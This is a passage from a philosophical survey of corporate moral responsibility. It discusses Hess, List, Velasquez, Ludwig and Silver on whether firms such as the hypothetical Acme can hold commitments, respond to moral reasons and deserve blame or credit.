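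A commitment can also grow out of a company's culture. Björnsson and Hess imagine that after a public outcry, some of Acme's employees become a little more careful with chemicals and more patient with greener methods. They aren't trying to change the company and may not notice that their own behavior has changed. Colleagues tolerate or encourage these small shifts, which become harder to reverse over time, until environmental care is normal at Acme. The same process could make a company less careful, with each tolerated shortcut making the next one easier.

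Hess claims that none of the earlier accounts, including French's and the one that List developed with Philip Pettit, leaves room for distributed decisions. Pankratz (2026), in *Grounded Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities*, describes Hess's work as an attempt to "de-idealize" those accounts, which favor what a company officially recognizes. Hess's approach is more realistic, but it gives up French's rules, which in principle let us look up whether a decision was the corporation's. We therefore need another way to tell a company's commitments from things its staff merely happen to do. For example, Acme is not committed to cycling just because half of its employees cycle to work.

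Björnsson and Hess answer that a commitment must be in a position to govern what the company does, and must belong to a system of states that responds to evidence and deliberation. It need not have a respectable origin. People form some beliefs through wishful thinking, and these are still beliefs because of the part they go on to play in reasoning and action. Similarly, a corporate commitment might start with a misunderstanding, or with a manager who abused the rules for his own benefit.

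This seems to be the right kind of test, though it will leave unclear cases. To find out whether Acme was committed to cutting corners or just employed many people who cut them, we would have to learn whether experienced staff taught newcomers to do it, whether managers drew up schedules that depended on it, and what happened to anyone who refused.

Hess can accept that companies and their members often agree, since companies hire people who share their outlook and employees absorb the outlook of their workplace. Disagreement makes it easier to see that Acme's commitment to profit is distinct from the treasurer's. But the commitments are distinct even when Acme and the treasurer agree, just as two people who both believe it will rain each have their own belief.

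### The safety device that no director wanted

List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, gives an example in which the difference is as large as it could be. The board of a firm has to decide whether to install a new safety device. The directors agree that the firm should install it if, and only if, three things are true: the danger is serious, the device is effective, and the firm can bear the cost. They disagree about which of these is false. On a board of three, the judgments could look like this:

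| | Is the danger serious? | Is the device effective? | Is the cost bearable? | Should the firm install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority of directors | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |
| The firm, voting on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three directors agree that their firm should install a device if the danger it guards against is serious, the device would work, and the cost is acceptable. Director 1 thinks it would cost too much, Director 2 thinks it wouldn't work, and Director 3 thinks the danger is too slight. Each accepts the other two premises and reasons correctly from her own views to the conclusion that the firm should not install the device. But if the board votes on each premise and lets the conclusion follow, every premise passes by two votes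 to one, and the firm must install a device that all three directors think it should not install.

The board could have voted directly on the device and rejected it. But if it had also voted on the premises, the firm would have held that the danger was serious, the device effective and the cost bearable, and that these were reason enough to install the device, while refusing to install it. Nobody could act sensibly on those commitments or explain them to a regulator. Voting only on the premises keeps the firm consistent, but it commits the firm to a conclusion that nobody on the board shares.

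At least three premises are needed for every director to oppose the device while a majority accepts each premise. A director who opposes the device must reject at least one premise, so if all *n* directors oppose it, there are at least *n* rejections. If a majority accepts each premise, fewer than *n*/2 directors reject each one, so two premises would receive fewer than *n* rejections in total. With two premises, a majority of directors could still oppose the device, but not all of them could.

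The same problem arises for other groups that must answer logically connected questions like these, as List and Pettit proved in 2002. Suppose a procedure accepts every consistent combination of individual judgments, gives the members equal weight, and settles each question by applying the same rule to the votes on that question alone. It will sometimes leave the group with judgments that are inconsistent or incomplete. A group that wants to avoid this has to give something up, and the board in the example gives up the requirement that its view about the device reflect its members' views about the device.

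The example shows that a firm's judgment on a question need not be a summary of its members' judgments on that question, since here not even one director shares the firm's view. But anyone who knew the nine votes on the premises and the board's procedure could work out what the firm would conclude, so its judgment still depends entirely on its members, though less directly than people tend to expect.

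This indirect dependence is enough to give the firm a pattern of responses that no director has. Suppose the device costs $100,000, and the most that Directors 1, 2 and 3 would call bearable is $80,000, $150,000 and $200,000 respectively. A majority will then accept any cost up to Director 2's limit of $150,000. Likewise, the firm's views of the danger and of the device each match those of the director with the middle view on that question, who could be a different person for each of the three questions. If the price rose or the danger turned out to be smaller, the firm would eventually change its decision, but not at the same points as any one director.

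The example does not prove that the firm grasps moral reasons. Every entry in the table could stay the same if the questions were whether a market is large, whether a product is better than its rivals and whether the launch is affordable. Even when the question is about danger, the board might care only because accidents interrupt production. The firm's status as an agent does not prove that it grasps moral reasons either, because List's definition of an intentional agent is undemanding. It requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both, and List grants that we can interpret a thermostat as meeting it. For a group to be fit to be held responsible, he and Pettit also require moral agency, access to the relevant information and free choice.

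Hess describes her point as simpler and broader than the one about voting. The mismatch between a company and its members arises whenever directors reason from the company's commitments, departments each settle part of a question, or habits spread through a workforce, even without a special distribution of votes.

### From commitments to a mechanism

Hess also relies on Ishtiyaque Haji's notion of an agent's "actional springs", the states, such as beliefs and desires, that give rise to its actions. Her argument that corporations are responsible runs roughly as follows.

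1. A corporation has commitments about facts and values that do the work of beliefs and desires.
2. These commitments arise through the corporation's own processes and need not match those of any member, so they belong to the corporation.
3. When members act for the corporation, their behavior depends on these commitments, so the corporation acts from actional springs of its own.
4. The corporation takes in information, including information about what it is doing, and changes its commitments and conduct accordingly.
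5. Its actions therefore come from its own reasons-responsive mechanism, which is what freedom and responsibility require.

The mechanism that produces a company's action is its members acting together on the company's commitments. To see whether this mechanism responds to reasons, we can hold it fixed and change the reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza do with people. If the clean version of the steel additives turned out to be extremely expensive, Acme would probably weaken its environmental commitment. If customers loved the clean version, Acme would advertise it and give it a larger place in its plans. These responses form an intelligible pattern. An interviewer who questioned Acme's spokesman and read the company's minutes would understand why it acted differently in the two cases.

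How we describe the mechanism matters here, as it did for the drug addict. On French's account, the mechanism seems to be only the official decision structure. The pollution from the line that nobody designed as a whole then did not come from the corporation's mechanism, just as a seizure does not come from a driver's deliberation. Hess describes the mechanism much more broadly, so that the pollution is something Acme did. Her description is more plausible in this case, because the company's ordinary way of working produced the line and would have produced a different one if it had treated leaks as important. But a description can also be too broad. If the mechanism is "whatever goes on at Acme", then Acme would count as responding to reasons even when a new owner dismissed the entire management. Hess excludes such cases by treating a commitment that someone imposes on a company, in violation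 of its existing ones, as external, like the effect of hypnosis on a person.

Step 3 is the most contentious. Haji himself doubts that collectives originate what they do, and a critic may say that a company is a puppet controlled by other people. Step 4 needs explaining first, because it isn't obvious what it means for a company, rather than one of its employees, to find something out.

### When has Acme noticed?

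In Hess's 2014 version of the story, Acme used to be careful about the environment, but its newer practices have become destructive. When Acme discovers the damage, it may reject, modify or affirm the practices.

Suppose a night-shift worker sees dead fish below the plant's outflow pipe and realizes what has happened, but tells nobody and changes nothing about how she works. Hess holds that she has discovered the damage but Acme has not. Now suppose she reports the fish to the plant manager, who orders repairs and changes the procedure for handling solvents, partly because Acme has a policy of protecting the river. Then Acme has discovered the damage too. Acme's discovery can start with one person's knowledge, but she or others must then change their own and other people's behavior in response, at least partly for reasons that come from commitments Acme already had.

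A member's response counts as the company's when the company's commitments help to explain it. If the worker acted entirely from private conscience and secretly blocked the pipe with a sandbag, the pollution might stop, but Acme's commitments would not have contributed to stopping it.

On Hess's view, a company can also discover something without any member noticing it. One clerk files invoices for unusually large amounts of solvent, a second logs complaints from anglers, and a third records a fine. Together, the files document the damage, and anyone inside or outside Acme who looked for the information could find it. As different costs accumulate, the purchasing department cuts its solvent orders, the maintenance team replaces some seals, and after a few years Acme again has a habit of good environmental practice, even though no one needed to connect the records.

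It is less clear when the discovery happens in this second case, but Acme seems to discover the damage when its departments begin to respond. If unread files were enough, a company would notice everything it recorded, and a discovery could have no effect on what it did. That would fit badly with the verdict on the silent worker, whose knowledge doesn't count because it has no effect. Until its departments respond, Acme is like the doctor who gave the wrong blood because she hadn't looked at the patient's chart. It doesn't know about the damage, but the information is within its reach, and it may be to blame for its ignorance.

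In the later version by Björnsson and Hess, Acme's competitor, B-Corp, publishes a detailed accusation that the steel additives line has polluted the river, and there is a public outcry. Acme quickly investigates and finds that the line uses the polluting chemicals, lacks certain safety measures and has been consuming more solvent than it should. The board votes unanimously to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes connected with the river and begins the long process of assessing the damage in order to clean it up.

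Björnsson and Hess maintain that all of this could happen even if no member believed Acme had done anything wrong. Some employees might think the pollution came from somewhere else, and others might think it was too minor to matter. They would still carry out the new policy, just as they carried out the plan to make steel additives whatever they thought of its prospects.

This example illustrates well how a company can act on a position that its members reject. It illustrates less well how a company can recognize a reason, because a position responds to evidence only if different evidence would have changed it. If the directors voted as they did because of what the investigation found, Acme's position depended on what had happened to the river. If they thought the accusation was false and voted as they did only to calm the public, the position depended on the outcry, and Acme would have adopted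 it even if the river had been clean. The directors' private reasons therefore affect what Acme's position responds to, even if, as Björnsson and Hess say, they may be irrelevant to what the position is.

Noticing in this sense doesn't require that Acme experience anything. A company can use reports, meetings and databases to do much of what consciousness is supposed to do for a person, such as combining information from many sources and making it available to guide action. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, defends the stronger view that corporations can have moral obligations, as Immanuel Kant understood them, without being conscious. Fischer and Ravizza's definition of moderate reasons-responsiveness doesn't mention experience either, although someone might argue that a being without experience could never really recognize a moral reason.

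### Could Acme have done otherwise?

Hess says little about whether a corporation could have acted differently than it did. List tries to fill this gap. He takes free will to require intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over one's actions, and he argues that companies such as Acme can have all three.

List points out that before a firm decides whether to enter a new market, its past and its commitments may leave both options open. Social scientists who explain the decision describe it as a choice between the two. List thinks that anyone who believes in firms because these explanations require them should believe in the choices too.

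List thinks that determinism need not be an obstacle to this, because the same history can be determined at one level of description and open at another. Suppose that everything a firm's managers do is determined, and that three different arrangements of opinion among them would each leave the firm undecided about the new market. Two of the arrangements lead inevitably to the firm's entering the market, and the other leads inevitably to its staying out. At the level of the managers, each starting point has a single outcome. At the level of the firm, the only starting point is being undecided, which can lead to either outcome. According to List, what is possible for a firm depends on the state of the firm, not on how its members realize that state. He adds that we have no good reason to think that the managers are determined in the first place. If they face open choices, so can the firm.

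Someone moved by the Consequence Argument is unlikely to be satisfied. That argument starts from the whole of the past, including the managers' actual arrangement of opinion. If this arrangement made entry inevitable, it is hard to see how a less detailed description could give the firm the power to stay out. List would reply that we routinely use different notions of possibility at different levels, as when we discuss what the weather or the economy could do, and that talk about what agents can do belongs at the level of agents.

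A reasons-responsiveness theorist in Fischer and Ravizza's tradition doesn't need to settle this. Suppose a regulator has secretly prepared an order that will force Acme to install a safety device if the board rejects the device. Unaware of the order, the board approves the device because of the danger to workers. Acme could not have avoided installing it, but it had guidance control, because the regulator never intervened and Acme's own process responded to the reasons. The argument about alternatives matters more to people who, like Wolf and Nelkin, think blame requires the ability to do otherwise.

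List's account of free will does not, taken alone, show that a corporation meets the moderate standard that guidance control requires. List thinks that because companies can meet a more demanding standard of free will, they also meet the less demanding ones that compatibilists have in mind. But he also says that chimpanzees arguably have a basic form of free will, because they pursue goals, choose between alternatives and control what they do, and they would still fail Fischer and Ravizza's test if they can't recognize moral reasons. List deals with this by making the capacity for normative judgment a separate requirement for responsibility.

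List's argument about causal control is more useful to a reasons-responsiveness theorist, whose theory requires that the corporation's commitments produce its actions. He counts a firm's intention as the cause of an action if the intention makes the difference, meaning that, other things being equal, the firm would not have acted without it, and that with it the firm would still have acted in slightly different circumstances.

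On the three-person board, the firm's judgment that it should install the device meets this condition, but some of the directors' votes made a difference too. Every premise passed by a single vote, so if Director 1 had changed her mind about the danger, the firm would not have installed the device. List accepts that such close cases can have difference-makers at both the individual and the corporate level. But if the board had nine directors, three holding each of the views in the table, every premise would pass by six votes to three. All nine would oppose the device, none of them could stop it by changing a single vote, and the firm would install it because of a judgment that only the firm had made.

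## Do a corporation's members do the responding for it?

Whenever a firm notices a moral reason and acts on it, people do the noticing and the acting. No single director on the nine-member board could have stopped the safety device, but only directors took part in the decision. When Acme discovered what it had done to the river, a worker saw the dead fish and a manager ordered the repairs. Without people, Acme's policies would have no effect. A critic can therefore accept everything Hess and List say about votes and departments and still insist that the capacity to respond to reasons belongs to people. On this view, a company's rules only transmit its members' responsiveness, as a megaphone transmits a voice.

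Philosophers have developed the objection in different ways. Ishtiyaque Haji doubts that corporations originate what they do. Manuel Velasquez holds that only the individuals who act can be responsible. Kirk Ludwig thinks we can make sense of talk about what companies do without supposing that any company acts.

### Puppets

*The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* describes the worry that corporations are "effectively puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces". The image shows why a pattern of responses may not be enough for responsibility. Suppose a puppeteer steers a marionette around a toddler. The marionette would have gone straight if the toddler hadn't been there, so its path depends on a moral reason. But nobody would praise the marionette, because the puppeteer recognized the reason and acted on it.

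Hess replies that corporations act from their own actional springs. This reply is convincing because a puppeteer stands outside the puppet, whereas Acme's engineers and clerks are parts of Acme and act on its commitments. Even a new chief executive rarely has a puppeteer's control. Hess notes that new executives usually make changes gradually, and only after much negotiation over the existing commitments and structures.

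According to *Do group agents have free will?*, Haji thinks that group agents face an "uphill battle" if they have to be the "ultimate originators" of their actions. People founded Acme and wrote its first policies, so its commitments trace back to choices that Acme didn't make. But a human being's values also trace back to things she didn't choose, such as her parents and her genes. List argues that if free will required control over the whole history behind a choice, nobody would have it, and we could no longer use the concept to distinguish what agents do freely from what they don't.

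A defender of Haji might say that a woman's parents stop steering her when she grows up, while people go on operating Acme every day. That is true, but it makes the objection about who is acting now, which is Velasquez's subject. Hess also thinks that most of the difficulties Haji raises, and those that led McKenna to doubt that collectives can meet his standards, arise only for the accounts of French and the philosopher Margaret Gilbert.

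### Whose plan and whose hands?

Velasquez has argued since 1983 that an act originates in the person who planned it and carried out the plan with a body under his or her direct control. A clerk can directly move her own fingers but not a colleague's, and Acme has no body of its own to move. The philosopher Kenneth Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, reports that Velasquez grants that corporations exist and that their behavior consists of what their employees do, but denies that this behavior is action by the corporation.

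The body requirement is not very persuasive by itself. It excludes corporations because it describes how creatures with bodies act, and anyone who thinks companies act will see no reason to accept it. The intention requirement is more serious. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, accuses his opponents of misunderstanding "as-if" intentionality. We say that a plant wants more light, meaning that it behaves as if it did. If talk of Acme's intentions is like this, it doesn't show where Acme's acts originate.

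Velasquez also claims that a core argument for treating the corporation as a separate agent rests on a mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A crowd can fill a square although no single person does, and we don't conclude that the crowd is an extra being in addition to the people. Similarly, a board might accept a proposal that every director rejects without being an extra agent in addition to the directors.

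The vote on the safety device doesn't by itself show that the firm makes judgments. Whether the firm does depends largely on what judging requires. Functionalists about the mind hold that a state is a belief if it plays the role of a belief, whatever it is made of, and on that view Acme's positions are good candidates for beliefs. Silver reports that Velasquez admits that functionalism would save corporate agency but rejects it in an endnote, and that Ludwig dismisses it just as quickly.

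Silver thinks this impasse is unsurprising. In one of the best-known arguments against functionalism, Ned Block imagines the citizens of China copying the pattern of signals between neurons in a brain. Many people find it obvious that the nation as a whole would not feel pain. Defenders of corporate agency are asking these people to accept functionalism in the kind of case that made them doubt it.

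### The piano and the board

Ludwig, in his version of the objection, accepts that groups exist but argues that we should analyze sentences about what they do without treating the group itself as the one acting. "The three brothers carried the piano downstairs" can be true without a fourth carrier, because each brother contributed to one event, the carrying, even though none of them carried the piano alone. Companies are more complicated, since a spokesman can announce a merger in the company's name while most of the staff are asleep. But his words count as the company's because other people have given him that role.

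An analysis like Ludwig's is harder to refute than Quinton's claim that a group's beliefs are really its members' beliefs. The vote on the safety device is a problem for Quinton because no director held the firm's view. On Ludwig's kind of analysis, "The firm decided to install the device" doesn't imply that anyone favored installing it. It means roughly that the directors voted in a way that settled the matter under a rule they had accepted. Hess therefore needs a further reason to think that the firm's decision involves more than people acting under rules.

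### Neurons and employees

On Hess's account, a group of people constitutes a corporation when its members are able and inclined to coordinate their actions by a rational point of view that need not be any one person's. Similarly, a piece of marble can constitute a statue. The statue is not a second lump of stone beside the marble, but the marble could have existed without being a statue, and Acme's employees could likewise exist without Acme. In *Re-bunking corporate agency*, Hess uses this kind of account to reject the charge that she counts the members' intentions twice, once as theirs and once as the company's. She thinks the charge comes from ignoring the metaphysics of the corporate agent.

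Hess also compares members with neurons. When a woman decides whether to drive home after several glasses of wine, a vast number of her neurons fire, and she would decide nothing without them. But we don't conclude that the neurons made the decision and that she is their puppet. Hess thinks members play roughly the same role in a corporation's deliberation as neurons play in a person's, though she grants that there is more to deliberating than neurons firing.

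List draws a similar parallel about causation. Jaegwon Kim argued that if mental states are distinct from the physical states of the brain, they cause nothing, because the physical states already cause everything the mental states are supposed to. The corresponding argument about companies is that the members cause everything a company does, leaving nothing for the company's intentions to cause. Anyone who rejects Kim's argument about minds needs a reason to accept its counterpart about companies.

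A critic can point out that employees understand what they are doing and neurons don't. This difference weakens the comparison between employees and neurons. No part of the woman recognizes the danger to other drivers, so if she doesn't recognize it, nothing does. At Acme, the worker and the manager have both recognized the harm to the river, and it is not clear what is left for Acme to recognize. The brain shows that a whole can have a capacity that its parts lack, but it doesn't show that a whole also has the capacities its parts already have.

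But the difference also helps the corporation's case. Doubts about whether an arrangement of files and budgets could grasp a moral reason are less pressing if the arrangement includes people who can. A worker who reports dead fish because she sees what the solvent is doing to the river brings an understanding into the company's process that no file could supply.

The critic needs to show that Acme's capacity consists only of its members' capacities, and this seems false. Imagine two chemical companies whose employees are equally observant and conscientious. At one, a report of dead fish goes to a manager who has to investigate it within a day. At the other, it goes to an inbox that nobody opens. The first company would respond to pollution in a wide range of situations and the second in hardly any, because their people are connected differently.

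Velasquez and Ludwig could reply that the example contains only connected people and no extra mind. They may be right, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires a mechanism that responds to reasons, and a mechanism can consist of people connected in a certain way.

### Acting for reasons without a mind

Silver tries to avoid the dispute about corporate minds. The standard theory of action, which goes back to Donald Davidson, holds roughly that behavior is an action when mental states that provide or reflect the agent's reasons cause it in the right way. For example, a man walks to the refrigerator because he wants milk and believes there is some inside. Silver thinks these mental states matter because they let the man register a reason and act on it. He therefore replaces "mental" events with "internal" events in the definition of action. On his view, anything inside an agent can play this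 role, and in a group the members can play it.

Silver uses Amazon's purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods as an example. Management sets a strategy, analysts look for companies to buy because of it, directors weigh the proposal against it, and other employees carry out the purchase. Each may have private reasons for doing a good job, but the strategy explains why the work takes the form it does. Silver finds plausible Raimo Tuomela's suggestion that people acting under a group's authority let its reasons replace their own. If the analysts find that Whole Foods is worth buying only below a certain price, whether Amazon buys it will depend on the price. In Silver's view, the company then acts for a reason, whether or not it has a mind. But if managers had pushed through a purchase that Amazon had no reason to make, the purchase would not have been a corporate action, although it would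 still have been something the company did.

Silver accepts the critic's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that groups don't need mental states for this purpose "because they have us as members to do it for them", and he thinks a group responds to its reasons through members who register and act on them. This does more than rename the critic's position, because the reasons bear on Amazon's aims, and an analyst can register them without sharing those aims, and might even regret that Amazon is buying grocers at all.

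Silver argues that a group's lack of a mind would not automatically rule out its being responsible, because on accounts such as Fischer and Ravizza's, Wolf's and Nelkin's, responsibility depends on the ability to respond to reasons. Other philosophers tie responsibility to being able to answer for what one has done. Silver thinks companies may be able to do this too, since, as Pettit argues, an authorized spokesperson who states the company's reasons commits the company to them, rather than merely reporting what they probably were.

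Silver acknowledges that someone still has to show that groups respond to reasons well enough, and McKenna doubts that they do. The moderate standard also requires an agent to recognize some moral reasons, and a company that refuses to overpay for a grocer is responding to a reason, but not a moral one.

### The leak that nobody foresaw

These positions differ most over a harm that no member foresaw. Acme's production line has no containment tank for its solvent, because no department saw the whole plan. Suppose the solvent leaks and poisons the wells of a nearby village, although everyone involved did their job with ordinary care.

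Nobody was steering Acme toward an unprotected line, so the puppet image doesn't fit this case. Anyone who insists on an ultimate originator won't find one inside or outside the company.

Velasquez has to look for a person who planned to run a line that would pollute if it leaked, but nobody planned that. He could say that someone in finance should have asked about the tank, but his account of where an act originates covers intentional acts, so he would have to treat her failure to ask separately. If she took ordinary care, then on his view it seems nobody is to blame for the poisoned wells.

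Ludwig can agree that Acme built a dangerous line, in the sense that several people each did something and the combined result was a dangerous line. The villagers can then truthfully say that Acme built it, but they have nobody to blame for the combination.

Hess counts the line as something that Acme did, but that alone doesn't make Acme responsible. Acme's way of working must also enable it to recognize moral reasons and, if the requirement suggested by Tony's case is right, this particular one. One test is whether someone would have compared the engineers' assumptions with the budget if the leak had threatened a school next door. If Acme has a safety review that usually catches such things, it overlooked something it could have noticed and is a suitable target of blame. If it has no review and never catches anything of the kind, it seems to have an excuse.

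That result is perverse, because the worse a company is organized, the better its excuse. The best reply is to look at an earlier time, as we did with the doctor who skipped the chart. Suppose Acme had narrowly contained a smaller leak two years before, and its managers discussed the incident and did nothing. Acme could then have seen that it needed a review, and it is to blame for not having one. If there was never such an occasion, any blame must fall on the people who organized the company badly.

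Silver discusses someone who waves to greet a friend, having forgotten a promise not to wave. The greeting is intentional, but any offense is unintentional, because no reason to offend motivated the wave. On this account, Acme ran the line for profit, a reason its members registered, and poisoned the wells unintentionally. Acme may still be to blame, since people are often to blame for what they do unintentionally. But if a company registers reasons through its members, Acme could have recognized the danger only if some of them could have, alone or by putting together what they knew.

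After real disasters, people are strongly drawn to blame the company. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, and almost two hundred people died. As List recounts, an inquiry found that the operating company had very bad safety standards, but the law held nobody responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm. One commentator described the sloppiness as running through the company from top to bottom, and it is hard to believe that no employee had noticed any of it, so the ferry is probably not a pure case of a problem that nobody saw.

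List thinks that companies can be responsible, but he warns against inferring this just because there would otherwise be too little blame for a harm. Some harms may leave such a shortfall. If an unforeseeable stampede injures people in a town center and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, we have no reason to look for a culprit. Acme's case differs from the stampede only if Acme, unlike the crowd, has a process that can take reasons into account.

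Blaming Acme need not excuse its members. Hess holds that members can be morally responsible for their own contributions to a company's commitments and to the actions that follow from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* discusses a similar point from Michael Zimmerman. If people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, it would be odd for each of them to become less responsible whenever another person joins in.

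### A company of swindlers

Could a company respond to moral reasons if none of its members could? Suppose Acme gradually replaces its staff with people like the swindler described earlier, who can't see harm to others as a reason against anything, but keeps its old rules. A worker who finds dead fish still reports them because the rules require it and she wants to keep her job. The manager still orders repairs for similar reasons.

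For a while, Acme would behave much as before. But its rules would cover only the harms their writers had foreseen. If a new solvent started to give the villagers headaches, nobody at Acme would see this as something to report or as a reason to change the rules. Acme's conduct would still show traces of moral understanding, but only the understanding of people who had left.

The members who register reasons might not all have to be human. Silver imagines a program that works out a firm's best strategy from its market position, leaving employees to carry out the directives, and he thinks this would still be group action. But tracking a market position is much easier than seeing why the villagers' headaches matter, so the example doesn't show that a company could do without members who understand moral reasons.

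Corporate responsiveness to moral reasons, at least in companies as they now exist, therefore depends on members who are themselves responsive. It doesn't depend on any particular member, or on anyone having noticed the reason that the company missed. Responsive members aren't enough, however, because a company whose reports go to an unopened inbox will ignore what even its most conscientious members can see.

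## Does a corporation respond to moral reasons or only to their costs?

Suppose that Acme's plant manager reads the report about the dead fish and orders repairs that stop the pipe from leaking solvent into the river. We can't tell from the repairs whether Acme responded to the harm or only to the fine and bad publicity it expected if the leak became known. In the second case, it would have let the pipe keep leaking if nobody had been likely to notice.

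Some simple arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Say that Acme saves *G* dollars a year by leaving the pipe alone, that discovery would cost it *F* dollars in fines and lost sales, and that the probability of discovery in any year is *p*. A company that counts only money will repair the pipe if

*p* × *F* > *G*

If *G* is $2 million, *F* is $15 million and *p* is 10%, the expected cost of discovery is $1.5 million, and the company leaves the pipe alone. If a new inspector raises *p* to 20%, the expected cost rises to $3 million, and the company repairs it. The harm to the river, *H*, doesn't enter the calculation. A company that also counts the harm for its own sake, at *w* dollars per unit, will repair the pipe if

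*p* × *F* + *w* × *H* > *G*

Suppose Acme repairs a leaking pipe once an inspector arrives. A company that responds to moral reasons would do this, and so would one that responds only to its costs. To find out which kind of company Acme is, we would have to know what it would do about a worse leak that carried the same fine, or about a leak that nobody would ever discover.

Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard is lenient here. It requires an agent to recognize some moral reasons, but the reason the agent would act on can be of any kind. A company with a very small *w* considers the harm every time and nearly always chooses the savings. It can therefore be responsible for the leak, as long as some fine would make it stop. Only a company whose *w* is zero fails the standard.

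A person can recognize a moral reason privately and do nothing about it, but a company's recognition has to leave some trace in how it makes decisions, since the silent night-shift worker's knowledge didn't count as Acme's. For example, an engineer might estimate the damage, or a committee might have to explain why it is overriding an objection. Without any such trace, we have no grounds for saying that the company saw the reason and ignored it.

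### A company that counts only money

In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm compare a corporation that always justifies itself by reference to profit to a psychopath who can't see other people's pain as a reason against anything. Such a corporation may be unable to treat other people's claims as reasons in themselves, in which case it isn't a moral agent. Or it may be able to but fail to do so, in which case it is acting immorally. Since corporate explanations can be insincere, they think a company's day-to-day operations are better evidence of which is true.

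Founders who wanted to exempt their company from moral responsibility could write a charter requiring managers to maximize profit and to consider harm to others only where it affected profit. If everyone obeyed perfectly, the company would fail Fischer and Ravizza's standard, and resentment toward it would be inappropriate however much harm it caused. Any blame would fall on the founders, who could recognize moral reasons when they wrote the charter, and on the employees, who can still recognize them.

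It would be hard to run a real company this way. Employees have their own understanding of harm, and some will argue with a manager or refuse to sign off on a dangerous design. If colleagues listen to them, the company will give harm a weight that its charter doesn't mention. A company can also aim chiefly at profit and still refuse certain ways of earning it, just as most people refuse certain ways of earning a salary.

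A charter that names moral aims gives managers grounds for spending that no fine would justify. Acme's environmental commitment works this way if an engineer who cites it when asking for a containment tank sometimes gets one. If she never gets one, the commitment is only a slogan. The law may also limit how far a company can change its procedures if, as Morrison and colleagues note, it gives complete primacy to shareholders.

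### Who is entitled to complain?

In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from United Airlines Flight 3411. United first tried to blame Dao. This brought a surge of abuse on social media and threats of a boycott, and United then apologized. A public relations specialist described the apology as "back-against-the-wall, through-gritted-teeth".

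Morrison and colleagues find it striking that United provoked so much outrage by denying responsibility, and they explain the outrage with ideas from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. If John stops because he thinks harassment is bad in general, he acts on a moral reason but treats Jane only as someone who pointed it out. On Darwall's view, Jane is entitled to demand that John stop, and her demand gives him a new reason to stop, which he has to weigh because it comes from her.

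A corporation is a moral agent, on this account, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Attitude.** Other people can form reactive attitudes, such as resentment, toward it.
- **Address.** They can start a dialogue with it by expressing those attitudes.
- **Authority.** It can acknowledge their moral authority. It must be able to treat them as sources of moral reasons, to consider its own conduct from their standpoint, and to respond appropriately, either by justifying what it did or by admitting fault, making amends and changing.

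A company can meet the Address condition only if people have a forum for speaking to it, such as a complaints form, a court or a social network. A company that listens only to shareholders and financial analysts doesn't meet the condition. Nor does a company whose only forum is Twitter, if it hires someone to read the comments but nobody passes them on to the people who govern it.

A company does not meet the Authority condition if it attends to complaints only for instrumental reasons. If United treated Dao's complaint only as a threat to ticket sales, it did not treat him as someone entitled to complain. The condition also requires more than sensitivity to harm. Acme might repair its pipe for the river's sake, even with no inspector around, but be unable to give any weight to the villagers' demands. Such a company could be responsible on Fischer and Ravizza's account, but it would not be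 a moral agent on the second-personal account.

This leads to an awkward verdict about ImpactCo, an imaginary charity that runs good schools in the developing world. Its staff believe it must protect its ability to operate above all else. When ImpactCo learns that an employee has sexually abused children at one of the schools, it recognizes that this is a terrible crime. It weighs justice for the children against the funding it would lose, concludes that the truth is unlikely to come out, and covers up the abuse. Morrison and colleagues conclude that ImpactCo is not a moral agent, because its culture allows it to acknowledge the victims only to the extent that they affect its mission.

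ImpactCo illustrates how an organization with a benevolent purpose can be callous toward the people it harms. But if it really weighs justice for the children against money, it recognizes a moral reason and decides against it. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it is then a clear target of blame, provided that something, such as a likely police investigation, would have changed its decision. If the children matter to it only as a threat to the mission, it gives justice no weight at all. The example seems to describe ImpactCo both ways. The first description is closer to the organizations that people actually accuse of cover-ups, and it would be strange to exempt them from blame.

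### Doing right without earning credit

Companies also do things that look admirable. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, the software company Salesforce promised to double the number of Black employees in leadership positions and to spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. A cynic can agree that these promises were right but suspect that the company was only protecting itself from criticism and unhappy staff.

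In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom argues that responding to the moral reasons that make an action right is not enough for a person to deserve credit for it. He says many philosophers think it is enough. In his example, Charity and Carey each help someone because that person needs help. Charity enjoys helping the way someone else might enjoy baking bread, but she has no particular concern for the people she helps. Carey doesn't especially enjoy helping, but she cares about the person. Rozeboom thinks Carey deserves much more credit, because Charity's enthusiasm only happens to lead her to the right action and would lead her astray with someone who was better off without her help.

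If credit requires care or respect, companies seem unable to earn it, because these attitudes involve feelings. Rozeboom replies that credit depends on direct concern rather than feelings. Direct concern is a reliable disposition to take people into account whether or not they bear on one's other aims. A company can have this disposition through its procedures. For example, it could require that any policy affecting contractors' personal lives leave room for their own decisions, and that managers ask for contractors' views and ignore them only for very strong, morally comparable reasons.

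The people who run the procedure need not respect contractors. An employee may enforce it to earn a bonus. The chief executive may have supported it because he expects it to encourage innovation, and the chief financial officer because it reduces turnover. The company may also have first adopted the procedure because of legal threats. Rozeboom points out that parents teach children to respect others partly by threatening to punish them, and that the children can later deserve credit for this respect if it no longer depends on the threat.

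Companies may find it harder than children to meet that last condition. If the chief financial officer would drop the procedure as soon as turnover became cheap, the company's respect for contractors still depends on costs. In reply to a similar worry, Rozeboom argues that we should hold an agent's motives fixed when we judge the agent. A company's procedures are its motives, so dropping the procedure would change those motives, and how easily that could happen is a separate question.

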